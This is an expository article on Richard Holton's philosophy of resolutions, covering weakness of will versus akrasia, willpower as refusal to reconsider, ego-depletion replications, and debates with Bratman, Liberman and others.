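# Richard Holton on resolutions: intentions that resist reconsideration

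## What a resolution is, and what it has to withstand

For the philosopher Richard Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat the contrary inclinations they expect to have when the time comes to act. The usual example is deciding to give up smoking. Holton set out the idea in a 1999 article, "Intention and Weakness of Will", and developed it in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (Oxford University Press, 2009). In the book, which draws heavily on experimental psychology, he argues that people keep resolutions mostly through willpower, an effortful refusal to reopen the question, and that this refusal can be rational.

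Philosophers had mostly asked how anyone can intentionally do one thing while believing that something better is available. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton instead asks how a resolution can sometimes withstand a desire that develops later, since it is easy to see how such a desire could overcome it.

### Intentions in Bratman's planning theory

Holton takes his general account of intention from Michael Bratman, who set out the planning theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). An older view, usually named after Hume, explains intentional action by beliefs and desires alone. On that view, people act on their strongest desire, given what they think they can get. Bratman adds intentions as a third kind of mental state that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires.

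Someone who intends to eat at a certain restaurant on Friday has settled the matter. They stop comparing restaurants, book a table and turn down another invitation, and a friend can arrange to meet them there. Unless they revise the intention, it will lead them to go without any further decision. Intentions can do this because they are stable, meaning that they tend to persist. Ginet, in his review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, calls Bratman's view the dominant one by now, and explains that creatures like us need such states because our cognitive powers are limited and we have to coordinate with other people and with our own future selves. An agent who worked everything out afresh at each moment could do neither. Stability is also a rational requirement, so it is irrational by default to drop an intention before carrying it out, though good reasons can override this.

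### Two definitions of a resolution

On this picture, intentions save thought and make joint plans possible. Holton adds that they also protect the result of earlier reasoning from later temptation. Suppose that at noon a woman judges that she should spend the evening working, and that this is also what she most wants to do. She knows that by evening she will want something else more. Normally, she would simply decide now to work, forming an intention meant to stay firm against the desires she foresees.

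In 1999 Holton called such states "contrary inclination defeating intentions"; he later used "resolutions", which he found somewhat easier to say. The contrary inclinations can be desires, beliefs or emotions, and they need not be tempting in the everyday sense. For example, a climber with his arm stuck between two rocks may form a resolution to cut it off, partly to overcome his urge not to.

The 2009 book describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and "a further intention not to let that intention be deflected", as quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016). Ginet describes the second as an intention not to abandon the first, and Liberman as an intention not to reconsider it. To reconsider an intention is to suspend it and ask again what to do, which may or may not end in revising it, that is, in changing or dropping it. A dieter could firmly intend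 never to abandon the diet and still reconsider it every night. Liberman's reading fits the rest of the book better, since Holton thinks that reopening the question often leads a strongly tempted person to give in.

Ferrero (2012), in a review article on *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, doubts that resolutions are a special kind of intention. Anyone who plans ahead assumes, usually implicitly, that later inclinations may conflict with the plan, and much of the point of a plan is to withstand them. So most intentions are resolutions, and the "simple" intentions that Holton contrasts with them are the exception. If that is right, Bratman's theory already had room for resolutions.

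Ferrero seems right about how many intentions have to withstand contrary desires. Even the intention to catch an early train has to withstand the desire to stay in bed. But this weakens Holton's account less than it might, because he mainly needs a distinction between two ways of giving up an intention. Someone who drops one restaurant for another because of a new craving is fickle, while someone who drops a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat is weak-willed, which is a more serious charge. Ferrero accepts that these are different defects with different sources. He objects to the sharp division of intentions into two kinds, and a scale of how much opposition the agent foresaw would probably serve Holton as well.

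### Weakness of will and akrasia

Since at least the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have tended to equate weakness of will with akrasia, which is acting intentionally against one's own present judgment of what is best. Holton separates the two with the example of a man who thinks all the arguments favor giving up meat but keeps eating it. The man is akratic, but whether he is also weak-willed depends on his history. He may have vowed many times to stop and given way each time to "rare steaks and slow-cooked offal", or he may cheerfully concede the inconsistency and say he never intended to stop. Holton thinks we would call him weak-willed only in the first case. In the second, his conduct is odd, even culpable, but he hasn't failed to keep a resolution because he never made one.

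In 2009 Holton defined weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution under pressure from the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. Someone who wavers, reconsiders the plan and then sticks to it is not weak-willed, because they haven't revised it. Nor is the unrepentant meat-eater, who has made no resolution to revise. The phrase "very inclinations" responds to Alison McIntyre's point that the desire that wins must be of the kind the resolution was designed to defeat. A man who starts smoking again because he has come to believe, on poor evidence, that cigarettes are harmless is credulous, but he is weak-willed only if the craving itself produced the belief.

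The definition also requires the revision to be unreasonable. Suppose someone resolves, out of mere curiosity, to go without water for two days. After one day the thirst is far worse than they had imagined, and they drink. They have revised the resolution because of exactly the desire it was supposed to defeat, yet we would hesitate to call this weakness. If anything, Holton says, the fault would lie with the person who held out, for being inflexible or stubborn. Strength of will therefore has a normative part as well, since it is the *reasonable* keeping of a resolution against such inclinations. The definition gives no test of reasonableness, so it needs a separate account of when it is rational to keep a resolution.

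### What people mean by "weakness of will"

In 1999 Holton also claimed that his notion of weakness of will was the ordinary one and that akrasia was a philosophers' invention. Alfred Mele, who thinks that a person can show weakness of will by going against either a judgment or a resolution, tested this claim on students in 2010. When he asked them to define the phrase, about 15 percent mentioned doing something one believes one should not do, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided against. He also told them about Joe, a smoker who judges it best to quit on New Year's Eve but never decides to. Eighty percent agreed that Joe displays some weakness of will.

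May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, were not satisfied with the Joe study. Joe talks about having to psych himself up to decide, so readers may have credited him with a resolution to make the decision, which he then breaks. "Some" weakness is also easy to grant. And when Mele asked whether Joe does *not* display any weakness of will, only 58 percent disagreed, where one would expect about 80. So they ran three experiments of their own. (A note on authorship credits May with the empirical work and Holton with "the criticism of Holton".)

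In the first experiment, 97 people, mostly students at Santa Barbara, each read one of four stories and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character displays weakness of will. Newman thinks it best to diet and plans to, but eats the donuts. Christabel thinks an affair would be wrong and disastrous, but plans to have it and does. Rocky thinks he should keep a promise to his mother not to play football, decides to play anyway, and then stays away out of fear. Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, plans to, and does. The second experiment, with 274 students, used a single character, Carl, whose doctor advises him against skydiving. Depending on the version, he resolves either to go or not to go, and then either jumps or does not.

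| What the character goes against | Mean rating, varied stories | Mean rating, skydiving stories |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both factors raised the ratings significantly in both experiments, which refutes the 1999 claim about ordinary usage. The results also count against Mele's view that either violation is sufficient, because Christabel and Rocky scored near the neutral midpoint of 4 rather than close to Newman. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion works like a prototype, with clear central cases and progressively less agreement as their features are removed.

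The skydiving scores are about a point lower, and May and Holton suspected that this was because nothing Carl does is morally bad. They tested the idea in a third experiment, with 117 students. Phil resolves to stay in and read, either French classics or Nazi texts, and then gives in to friends who want to go out, either for pizza and a movie or to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant kids. The average rating was higher when he went out to pick fights, rising from 5.23 to 5.73 if he had meant to read French classics and from 4.89 to 5.52 if he had meant to read Nazi texts. What he had resolved to read made no significant difference. So people are more likely to see weakness of will in a bad action, which Holton's definition does not predict.

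These experiments test the slogan that weakness of will is not akrasia more directly than they test Holton's full definition. May and Holton set the reasonableness clause aside because Mele was not disputing it. But the clause matters for the resolution-only stories. Rocky and Carl have both settled on something they think second best, so when they back out they do what they judged they should. Many readers could find that reasonable, in which case Holton's definition would not count Rocky and Carl as weak-willed. Rocky also just decides to play, and nothing in the story suggests that he foresaw his fear, so on Holton's account he may have had only a simple intention. Carl does resolve, and repeats his resolution to himself as his nerves get worse. In his stories, breaking a resolution moved the average rating by about 1.3 points and going against judgment moved it by about 0.7, whereas in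 the varied stories the two effects were nearly equal. This may mean that resolutions matter more when the story clearly contains one, though the difference in ratings between the two Carl stories with only one violation was not statistically significant.

Later experimenters have mostly studied the moral effect. Paulo Sousa and Carlos Mauro found that 60 percent of their participants denied that an agent was weak-willed when he broke an immoral commitment by acting well. They suggested that these participants tacitly assumed the agent also had a moral commitment, which he had kept. Doucet and Turri looked for this assumption and did not find it, which suggests that the morality of the action affects the ratings directly.

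The most useful follow-up for Holton is *Is a Bad Will a Weak Will?*, in which Rosas, Bermúdez and Gutiérrez Cabrera gave each of 710 students one of eight versions of a story about a man who can pay for a friend's life-saving treatment or let her die and inherit her savings. Across the sample, breaking a resolution and going against one's judgment again both had an effect. The students had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an appealing wrong answer. Among those who got at least two right, only breaking a resolution had a significant effect. Among those who got none right, going against judgment had a significant effect, and the effect of breaking a resolution just missed significance (p = 0.053).

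This gives Holton some support, since people who stop to check their first reaction use the phrase roughly as he said everyone did. The support is limited, because the test may partly measure skill with numbers, and even in the reflective group the resolution accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. The distinction between the two failings does not depend on which one the phrase refers to. Ferrero thinks ordinary usage has limited philosophical interest but finds the distinction convincing, adding only that loss of nerve, distraction and listlessness may also deserve the name.

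### Temptation as judgment shift

Akrasia and weakness of will are worth distinguishing because they don't always occur together. Holton thinks they usually don't in ordinary temptation, because temptation tends to change what people judge best, which he calls judgment shift. Temptation narrows their attention, and by the time someone who has resolved to quit smoking lights a cigarette, they typically think that this one is worth it. They are acting against their resolution but in line with their current judgment, so they are weak-willed but not akratic.

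Holton's main evidence is a 1983 study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, "Why Not Wait?". Children could have the sweet they liked less straight away, or wait and get the one they liked more. May (2009), in his *Review of Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that when the two sweets were initially close in value, children who had been strongly drawn to the immediate one tended to lower their valuation of the one they had originally preferred. But May points out that Karniol and Miller did not show that the children came to rank it below the other. Holton's claim that people who give in have typically reversed their judgment therefore goes beyond the data, even though the experience is familiar.

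Holton explains the shift by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. Temptation fills a person's attention with an urge, and when they notice it, they come to expect that they will give in. That expectation conflicts with their belief that it would be best to hold out, and the easiest way to remove the conflict is to change that belief. Liberman stresses that this is more than a brute causal push. Although the process is not fully rational, it lets people make sense of what they are about to do.

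Ferrero objects that the explanation is Holton's own addition, since Karniol and Miller's work supports the claim that judgment shifts but does not address how. He also thinks Holton leaves unexplained why a mere urge should make someone believe that they will act on it, and why, if that belief clashes with their judgment, they don't drop the belief and expect to hold out. Perhaps attention alone explains the shift. Someone who can think only about the good points of a cigarette may rate it higher without making any prediction about their own behavior. Ferrero notes that this rival account would preserve the difference between akrasia and weakness of will. That seems right, because Holton needs the shift, and the dissonance story is his best guess at its cause.

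Holton thinks addiction works differently. He draws on experiments by Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge in which animals wanted a reward out of proportion to how much they liked it. He conjectures that in human addicts, wanting becomes disconnected from judgment in a similar way. An addict can take a drug while still believing that it is not worth taking, and so be akratic as well as weak-willed.

Judgment shift also raises a problem about strength of will. If temptation changes what people think best, then those who hold out seem to act against their own judgment, which would make the strong-willed akratic. Holton replies, in the *Bibliography* on his website, that what a person actually judges is different from what they are disposed to judge. The smoker who holds out would decide in favor of the cigarette if she reconsidered, but she has not reconsidered, so her old judgment stands.

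This reply works only if something stops her from taking up the question, and judgment is unlikely to do so. In ordinary temptation judgment is liable to shift, and in addiction it has lost its influence over desire, so Holton concludes that it "cannot be the motor of resistance". Liberman, building on earlier critics, argues that the second intention in Holton's 2009 definition is also vulnerable, because whatever makes the cigarette attractive will make it equally attractive to drop the intention not to reconsider. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the same difficulty and adds that extra reasons for the second intention will not help, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. This leaves open what does the resisting if temptation can sway both judgment and the second intention.

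## How willpower keeps a resolution in place

Holton argues that people keep their resolutions through willpower, which he distinguishes from judgment, desire and intention. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he defends this view by comparing three models of what happens when a desire conflicts with a resolution.

On the Humean model, people act on their strongest desire, so anyone who keeps a resolution must have wanted to keep it more than they wanted the alternative. The augmented Humean model adds intentions, but people still act on whichever desire or intention is strongest. On the willpower model, what people do also depends on how good they are at sticking to their resolutions, so two people with equally firm resolutions and equally strong cravings may act differently.

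### The smoker's two beliefs

Suppose a smoker wants to give up soon, but just before each cigarette she would rather smoke it than not. She can satisfy both desires by smoking this one and giving up afterwards, but if she always acts on her strongest desire, she will never stop. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton calls this "one more won't hurt" reasoning and imagines a smoker who uses the same argument forty times a day.

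The Humean model can explain how she stops if she comes to hold two beliefs, which Holton labels as follows:

- **Effective:** if she resists this cigarette, she will give up for good.
- **Necessary:** if she doesn't resist this cigarette, she won't give up for good.

Without the first belief, she would see no point in resisting, and without the second, she could smoke now and still expect to give up later. If she holds both, her desire to give up gives her a reason not to smoke this particular cigarette. The idea comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who described self-control as a kind of bargaining between a person's successive selves. Holton adopts the beliefs without the successive selves.

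He doubts that a reasonable smoker would hold either of them. Refusing cigarettes often gets harder over the first few weeks, so one refusal is poor evidence that the smoker will keep refusing, and many people quit only after several attempts. The lecture notes also describe a temptation that is unlikely to recur, where resisting it seems to make no difference to future conduct.

Holton's main objection is that keeping a resolution takes effort. If the stronger desire simply won, he argues, holding out would not feel like a struggle, but it typically does. People's pulse and blood pressure rise when experimenters ask them to control their emotions, attention or thoughts. Holton thinks this effort also counts against the augmented model, in which an intention just outweighs a desire or fails to.

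This argument is weaker than Holton suggests. Being torn between two strong desires is also a struggle, as he admits of someone choosing from a long and attractive menu. He replies that the two kinds of effort feel different, and that people feel shame when they break a resolution but not when they regret passing up a dish. But a Humean could explain the shame as the result of a frustrated desire to be resolute.

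Beliefs and desires still matter on the willpower model, because people need some motive to make the effort. Holton compares this to running a mile, where the time depends on both how much the runner wants to do well and how fit they are. For someone with strong willpower, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough. Holton calls willpower a faculty in 2003, but Ferrero notes that in the book Holton eventually treats this as just another way of talking about a skill.

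### Rehearsal and reconsideration

Willpower is the skill of refusing to reconsider a resolution. People who suspend a resolution can no longer plan around it as a fixed point, and under strong temptation they tend to revise it. Holton compares this to removing the bolts from a sluice just to feel the force of the water, then being unable to hold it back. Desire may overwhelm people's judgment, corrupt it, or move them to act before they have made any judgment.

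People can seldom keep a resolution by never thinking about it. Someone who has been getting up at six to run for months may do it automatically, but by then they don't need willpower. Keeping a new resolution usually means interrupting an automatic habit, such as lighting up, and a smoker can't watch for that without thinking about cigarettes. She needs what Holton calls rehearsal, which is keeping the resolution in mind, and perhaps the reasons for it, without suspending it.

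Rehearsal can turn into reconsideration. Even dwelling on the benefits of holding out can make people give in. Holton cites Karniol and Miller's finding that this tends to happen when the reward for waiting is close in value to the immediate one. When the reward for waiting is much larger, dwelling on the benefits seems to strengthen their resolve.

Preventing the slide seems to require control over one's thoughts, and trying to suppress a thought usually makes it more insistent. Holton replies that some thoughts are easier to refuse than others. Almost everyone who is told not to think of the number two will fail, but almost everyone who is told not to do a long multiplication will succeed, because it requires several steps in a fixed order and they can decline to take them. He thinks that revising a resolution is more like the multiplication. The smoker can't keep the idea of a cigarette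 out of her head, but she can decline to go through the reasoning that ends in smoking it. He finds similar advice in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that the sin was dwelling on an evil thought, not having it.

Holton says he knows of no studies on this, and Ferrero notes that the experimental results don't cover it. The comparison also has a weakness, because Holton makes an exception for people so good at arithmetic that they see the answer at once, and a smoker who tells herself forty times a day that one more won't hurt is well practiced in that reasoning. Sarah Paul, in a review that Liberman quotes, argues that feeling tempted already involves considering a practical proposal, after which revision is "well-nigh automatic". If so, willpower will work better when giving in would take some thought than when the excuse is familiar.

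### The children who waited

Holton's evidence that people hold out by not reconsidering comes mainly from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who studied whether young children could put off a reward. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. Children who could see the two cookies did far worse than children who could not, although Mischel had expected the sight of the larger reward to help. Seeing the single cookie was just as harmful.

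The children who waited longest occasionally repeated their intention to themselves ("I'm waiting for the two cookies"), but mostly they covered their eyes, sang, made up games or tried to sleep. One of the most successful did fall asleep. Children who could see the cookies also waited longer when the experimenters encouraged them to think of the cookies as somehow unreal.

Holton thinks that seeing the cookies prompted children to reconsider, which the successful ones avoided doing. This fits how the successful children behaved, but perhaps looking at a cookie just makes a child want it more. That would also explain why seeing two cookies was as harmful as seeing one, since, as Holton points out, the reward for waiting was only more of the same.

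The children's behavior also fits poorly with Holton's emphasis on effort. He reserves "willpower" for effortful refusal, so the child who fell asleep was no longer using any. Holton says that all the children needed willpower at first and that some used it so effectively that they could then do without it. This is plausible, but it means the children who did best looked least like people struggling to keep a resolution.

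He adds that strong self-control in childhood is "a very good predictor" of later academic and social success. In a larger 2018 study, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan focused on children whose mothers had not finished college and found that waiting time at age four predicted achievement at fifteen only about half as strongly as in the original work. The link shrank by a further two-thirds when they controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. These findings suggest that willpower may benefit people less than Holton thought, but they don't affect his account of how it works.

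### Does willpower tire?

Holton argues that willpower is a separate capacity from evidence that using it in one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists call this effect ego depletion. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. In another, people who had suppressed their feelings during a film let go of a handgrip exerciser sooner. Doing math problems did not have this effect.

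Holton suggests that a single capacity serves different resolutions, which would explain why a resolution not to react to a film weakens a resolution to keep squeezing a handgrip. He says the capacity also seems to grow with exercise, since people who had spent time working on their posture were less prone to depletion. He allows, though, that they may only have become more confident.

Several large projects have since tested the effect by having many laboratories run the same procedures. In the table, *d* is the difference between the depleted and control groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) found an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a significant but very small effect. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic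 Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), the largest project, used tasks that experts on depletion had helped to choose, such as crossing out the letter "e" in a text before attempting unsolvable puzzles, and found no significant effect.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that the first task had usually been too mild. Their participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task, looking away from targets as they appeared, and then did a second task that required holding back a response. The effect was much larger and hardly varied between samples.

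| Project | Labs or samples | Participants | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (0.16 without likely random responders) |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (0.08 with no exclusions) |
| Dang and colleagues | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

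Roy Baumeister, one of the psychologists who introduced the theory, thinks the 2025 result should settle the matter. The review *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) had already called the effect's replicability "well established". In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister complains that the 2016 team rejected his suggested procedures because they wanted something quick to run on a computer, and so mostly failed to deplete anyone. He also says that an editor made another team move its positive analysis to an online supplement. If he means Vohs and colleagues, the positive result is also in their abstract. It came from an exploratory analysis that put back the 30 percent of participants they had excluded under rules set in advance.

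Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the 2025 finding but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. The original theory concerned a special resource that a few minutes of resisting cookies could deplete, and he points out that the new study doesn't support the many older experiments that used such brief tasks. He seems right, and those experiments include the kind Holton relied on.

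Both sides now hold a view Holton suggested in 2003. Baumeister thinks depleted people are conserving energy and can still perform well for a good incentive. Inzlicht thinks tired people become less willing to make an effort, rather than unable to. Holton guessed that the people squeezing the handgrip would have managed a few more seconds for a large sum of money. He thinks people who give in to temptation are rarely powerless to resist, and usually just decide that resisting is too hard.

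But this agreement undermines his argument for a separate capacity. If tiredness makes people less willing to exert themselves, a general reluctance to make an effort could explain why so many different resolutions weaken at once. That reluctance is close to a desire, so the augmented Humean model can allow for it.

The comparison of willpower to a muscle that tires quickly has therefore lost most of its support. Holton's account of how willpower works is less affected, because he never based it on these studies. He warned in a footnote that they gave no evidence for his conjecture that willpower blocks reconsideration. One of them even seemed to show that all choices are depleting, whether or not they involve a resolution. Holton answered that the participants had chosen under moral pressure from the experimenters, and that every decision may involve some refusal to reconsider. He conceded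 that if this second answer were right, he would have to revise his argument from effort. Even without depletion, he can distinguish rehearsal from reconsideration and maintain that suspending a resolution under temptation is dangerous.

### Whether temptation spreads to the second intention

Even if people hold out by refusing to reconsider, something has to sustain the refusal. To show that the second intention in Holton's 2009 definition can't do so reliably, Liberman relies on the principle that if people seem to have a reason to pursue an end, and see only one rational way of achieving it, they will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. For the smoker, the argument goes like this:

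1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to smoke.
2. She can make sense of her own smoking only if she does it on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to smoke.
3. It is irrational to intend both to smoke and not to smoke, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to smoke.
4. She can't rationally give up that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it.
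5. It is irrational to reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up the second intention.
6. She can't rationally give up the second intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to do that too.

Liberman thinks that Holton needs the first four steps to explain why temptation threatens a resolution, and that the last two merely repeat the reasoning. A third intention to protect the second would fail in the same way. She doubts that willpower would help, since people presumably put no more of it into the second intention than into the first.

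Holton could reply that an apparent reason to reconsider does no harm until the smoker acts on it, and that willpower is the ability not to act on it. On this reply, the smoker resists through willpower and doesn't need the second intention. Dropping it would require little change to Holton's view, since in 2003 he described a resolution as a single intention protected by willpower. Liberman doesn't claim that people never hold out, only that adding a second intention doesn't reliably help them. Her argument is a good one against the 2009 definition, but it doesn't undermine the 2003 account.

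She proposes instead that a resolution is an intention together with a *desire* not to reconsider it. People rationally act against their desires all the time, so the fifth step no longer follows. Desires also vary in strength, which would explain why a resolution to read *Don Quixote* is easier to break than one that matters to a career.

*Resolution and Resolve* turns Liberman's argument against this proposal. Temptation often removes the smoker's desire not to smoke, so it might also remove her desire not to reconsider. Liberman answers that the second desire also comes from the smoker's concern for carrying out her plans. But the smoker may care much less about that when tempted, and people can be effective without keeping every resolution. Liberman's answer explains why the smoker need not reason from losing the first desire to giving up the second, but temptation may still weaken the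 second directly.

### Failing without reconsidering

Some people seem to break a resolution without ever reconsidering it. Holton says that addicts resist in much the same way as anyone else, by monitoring what they do and refusing to reconsider. Ferrero thinks this is inconsistent with Holton's own view of addiction, on which the addict's judgment stays the same but no longer controls what she wants. Refusing to reconsider protects people from a change of judgment, but the addict needs to stop her desire from moving her to act, which Ferrero takes to be a different skill.

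Holton has a partial reply, because he thinks intentions move people to act directly, without help from a current desire. If the addict suspends her resolution, she loses something that was moving her to refuse the drug, even if her judgment stays sound, so she has a reason not to reconsider. But this reply works only if she must suspend the resolution before the craving can lead her to take the drug. If she can take it while still resolved not to, Ferrero is right that refusing to reconsider won't prevent her from giving in.

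*How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler 2024) describes a more ordinary failure. A writer decides to finish the next section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He answers some emails, gets coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, drafts two paragraphs and deletes one, consults a colleague and tidies his bibliography. With twenty minutes left, he has added a paragraph and a footnote. He gives in to a desire to do other things, but he never decides not to write. He has an excuse for each delay, such as needing a short break, and most of the delays could have been part of a productive morning.

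Schwenkler calls this "temptation to violation". It can happen because a decision to finish a section doesn't specify everything the writer must do or avoid to keep it. The writer is never inclined to reconsider his decision, so the ability to refuse to reconsider doesn't help him. The case also suggests that Holton defines weakness of will too narrowly, because the writer is irresolute even though he hasn't revised his decision.

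A writer who outlined the section over breakfast, canceled appointments and despaired at noon probably did intend to write it, though Schwenkler agrees that people in this position have sometimes secretly given up. It helps to make more specific resolutions, such as not to check email, but no list can cover every way of wasting a morning. If the writer forbids himself to do anything but write, he can still stare out of the window, and he may well write worse.

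Rehearsal looks more promising. If the writer had reminded himself at ten o'clock of what he had resolved to do, he might have noticed how little he had done. But he would still have had to judge whether reading another chapter counted as getting on with the paper, and Schwenkler points out that desire can corrupt this judgment too. Someone who has resolved not to smoke has an easier time, because he would find it hard to light a cigarette without realizing that he was breaking his resolution. Holton mentions such "bright lines" in his lecture notes, giving the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, which insists on never drinking. Refusing to reconsider protects a resolution like that much better than it protects a resolution to drink less or to get some writing done.

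## When it is rational not to reconsider

Refusing to reconsider may keep a smoker from smoking, but stubborn people also refuse to reconsider. Holton defines strength of will so that keeping a resolution counts only when it is reasonable to keep it. He therefore has to explain how it can be reasonable to keep a resolution that one would drop if one reconsidered.

### Two objections to holding out

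In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who enjoys her first cigarette of the day. Cigarettes won't kill her any time soon, but it is in her interest to give up in the near future, and she wants to. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to forgo this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to stop today, it is unreasonable to smoke it. The only difference is the date she picked, so her resolution seems to have created a reason not to smoke today. Bratman calls this bootstrapping, and he thinks people can't give themselves a reason to do something merely by intending to do it.

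The other objection comes from judgment shift. Rioux (2022), in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, describes Liam, who has resolved not to drink at a friend's wedding because he plans to run a marathon two days later. He knows that at the wedding he will think he should drink, and that he would regret drinking afterwards. If he keeps his resolution, he seems akratic. Holton can't reply that judgments made under temptation are always mistaken, because he thinks people can change their minds under temptation without being irrational. Liam may discover at the wedding that celebrating with his friends is better than he expected.

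### The two-tier account

Holton answers both objections with a two-tier account, adapted from the one Bratman gave for ordinary intentions. At the upper tier, a habit of not reconsidering is rational if people who have it generally do better at achieving their long-term goals. At the lower tier, a particular refusal to reconsider is rational if it comes from such a habit.

On this account, the smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to, but it doesn't give her a further reason against the cigarette. If she did reopen the question, her earlier decision would be one consideration among many and might not be decisive. Holton also considers a simpler reply, that breaking a resolution weakens the smoker's willpower and her confidence in it, which gives her an extra reason not to smoke today. He thinks this is true, but that the extra reason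 may not outweigh the pleasure of the cigarette.

Holton treats judgment shift the same way. In "Rational Resolve" (2004), he argues that it can be rational to leave two questions closed: what to do and what it would be best to do. If Liam leaves both closed at the wedding, his judgment does not shift, although it would if he reopened them.

Holton compares two ways of keeping resolutions to two ways of living under a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. Reconsidering resolutions but always deciding in their favor is like training oneself to get the answers wrong, which would mean learning to be irrational. Not reconsidering them is like avoiding long division whenever possible, which would be inconvenient but not irrational.

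Some bootstrapping remains in Holton's account. The date the smoker picked still determines whether it is reasonable for her to smoke this morning, and Holton writes of willpower's "bootstrapping features". He thinks they are harmless because the new reason concerns whether to deliberate, and because the habit of not reconsidering is generally beneficial.

Holton's account also makes rationality depend heavily on whether someone has actually reconsidered. In his lecture notes, he says that a person who reconsiders, decides that it would be rational to revise, and then doesn't revise is irrational, while a person who would have reached the same conclusion but never took up the question is not. Holton asks whether this makes rationality too fragile, and answers that it doesn't if reconsidering is "an involved business". It is less plausible that reconsidering is so involved when the excuse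 for giving up the resolution is already familiar.

### When to reconsider

Holton doesn't think there is a precise answer to which habits are rational. As Ferrero reports, he offers rules of thumb that can conflict, and calls weighing them an "exercise in practical psychology". The main ones are these:

- Don't reconsider when the pressure to do so comes from the temptation that the resolution was meant to overcome.
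- Reconsider when the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, or when changed circumstances have defeated its purpose.
- Reconsider when the resolution was trivial and the contrary desires turn out to be unexpectedly and justifiably strong, as when someone has resolved out of curiosity to go without water.

People can't use these rules as a checklist at the moment of temptation, since anyone who stops to ask whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. Holton says the habits must be unreflective and deeply ingrained. But a habit has to respond to changed circumstances, and a tempted person will readily believe that circumstances have changed. Rehearsing the reasons for a resolution may help, because someone who keeps them in mind can notice when they no longer hold without first suspending the resolution.

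Thoma (2017) discusses a harder case from Chrisoula Andreou in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. A woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labor. Her resolution wasn't trivial, and she is giving in to exactly the pain she resolved to bear, but her later preference may reflect what she cares about better than her earlier one did. Holton's rules need to allow for people who learn what an experience is like only by having it.

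### The argument with Bratman

Bratman accepts the two-tier account for ordinary intentions but treats temptation differently. Holton's lecture notes set out the principles that cause the trouble, and together they give the following argument:

1. It is irrational to form an intention that one expects it will be rational to abandon when the time comes to act. Bratman calls this the linking principle, and he limits it to cases where people expect to have rational control over what they do.
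2. What it is rational to do at that time depends on how the person ranks the options then. This is the standard view.
3. Someone who expects temptation expects to rank giving in above holding out.
4. So they expect that it will be rational to abandon the resolution, and they can't rationally form it now.

Decision theorists call someone who accepts the whole argument "sophisticated". Such a person will give in to temptation unless they can avoid it altogether. The opposite approach is to reject the standard view and let the earlier ranking decide. Bratman thinks this gives too little weight to people's agency at the time of action, as if they were machines locked into a plan.

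Holton's reply is that the linking principle is ambiguous. He distinguishes two versions of it and adds a principle that connects them:

- **Weak Link:** Don't form an intention if you now believe that, when the time comes, you should reconsider it and revise it.
- **Strong Link:** Don't form an intention if you now believe that you should revise it *if* you were to reconsider it when the time comes.
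- **Rational Reconsideration Principle:** If you now believe that reconsidering at the time of action would lead you reasonably to revise, then you should reconsider at that time.

Weak Link and the Rational Reconsideration Principle together imply Strong Link. Suppose Liam believes that if he reconsidered his resolution at the wedding, he should revise it. If he accepts the Rational Reconsideration Principle, he also believes that he should reconsider it there. He then believes that he should both reconsider and revise, so under Weak Link he should not form the resolution, as Strong Link requires. Strong Link would therefore rule out most resolutions against temptation, while Weak Link alone would not.

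Holton's counterexample to Strong Link is a naval battle. A commander's instruments show an attack coming from somewhere within an arc of 30 degrees. She could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and respond with a single missile. But she expects more attacks that will need her attention, so she forms the intention to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. She knows that if she reconsidered, she would work out the position and sensibly switch to one missile. Strong Link implies that she should not form the intention, yet forming it is clearly reasonable.

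Since Strong Link follows from the other two principles, one of them must also be false. The battle is not a counterexample to Weak Link, because the commander doesn't believe that she should reconsider. The Rational Reconsideration Principle must therefore be the false one, since it would require her to spend time on the calculation merely because the result would change her mind.

This refutes Strong Link as a general principle, but temptation differs from the battle because Liam has all evening to reconsider, whereas the commander has no time to spare. Bratman could adopt a narrower principle that applies only when reconsidering has little downside, and the ship would not be a counterexample.

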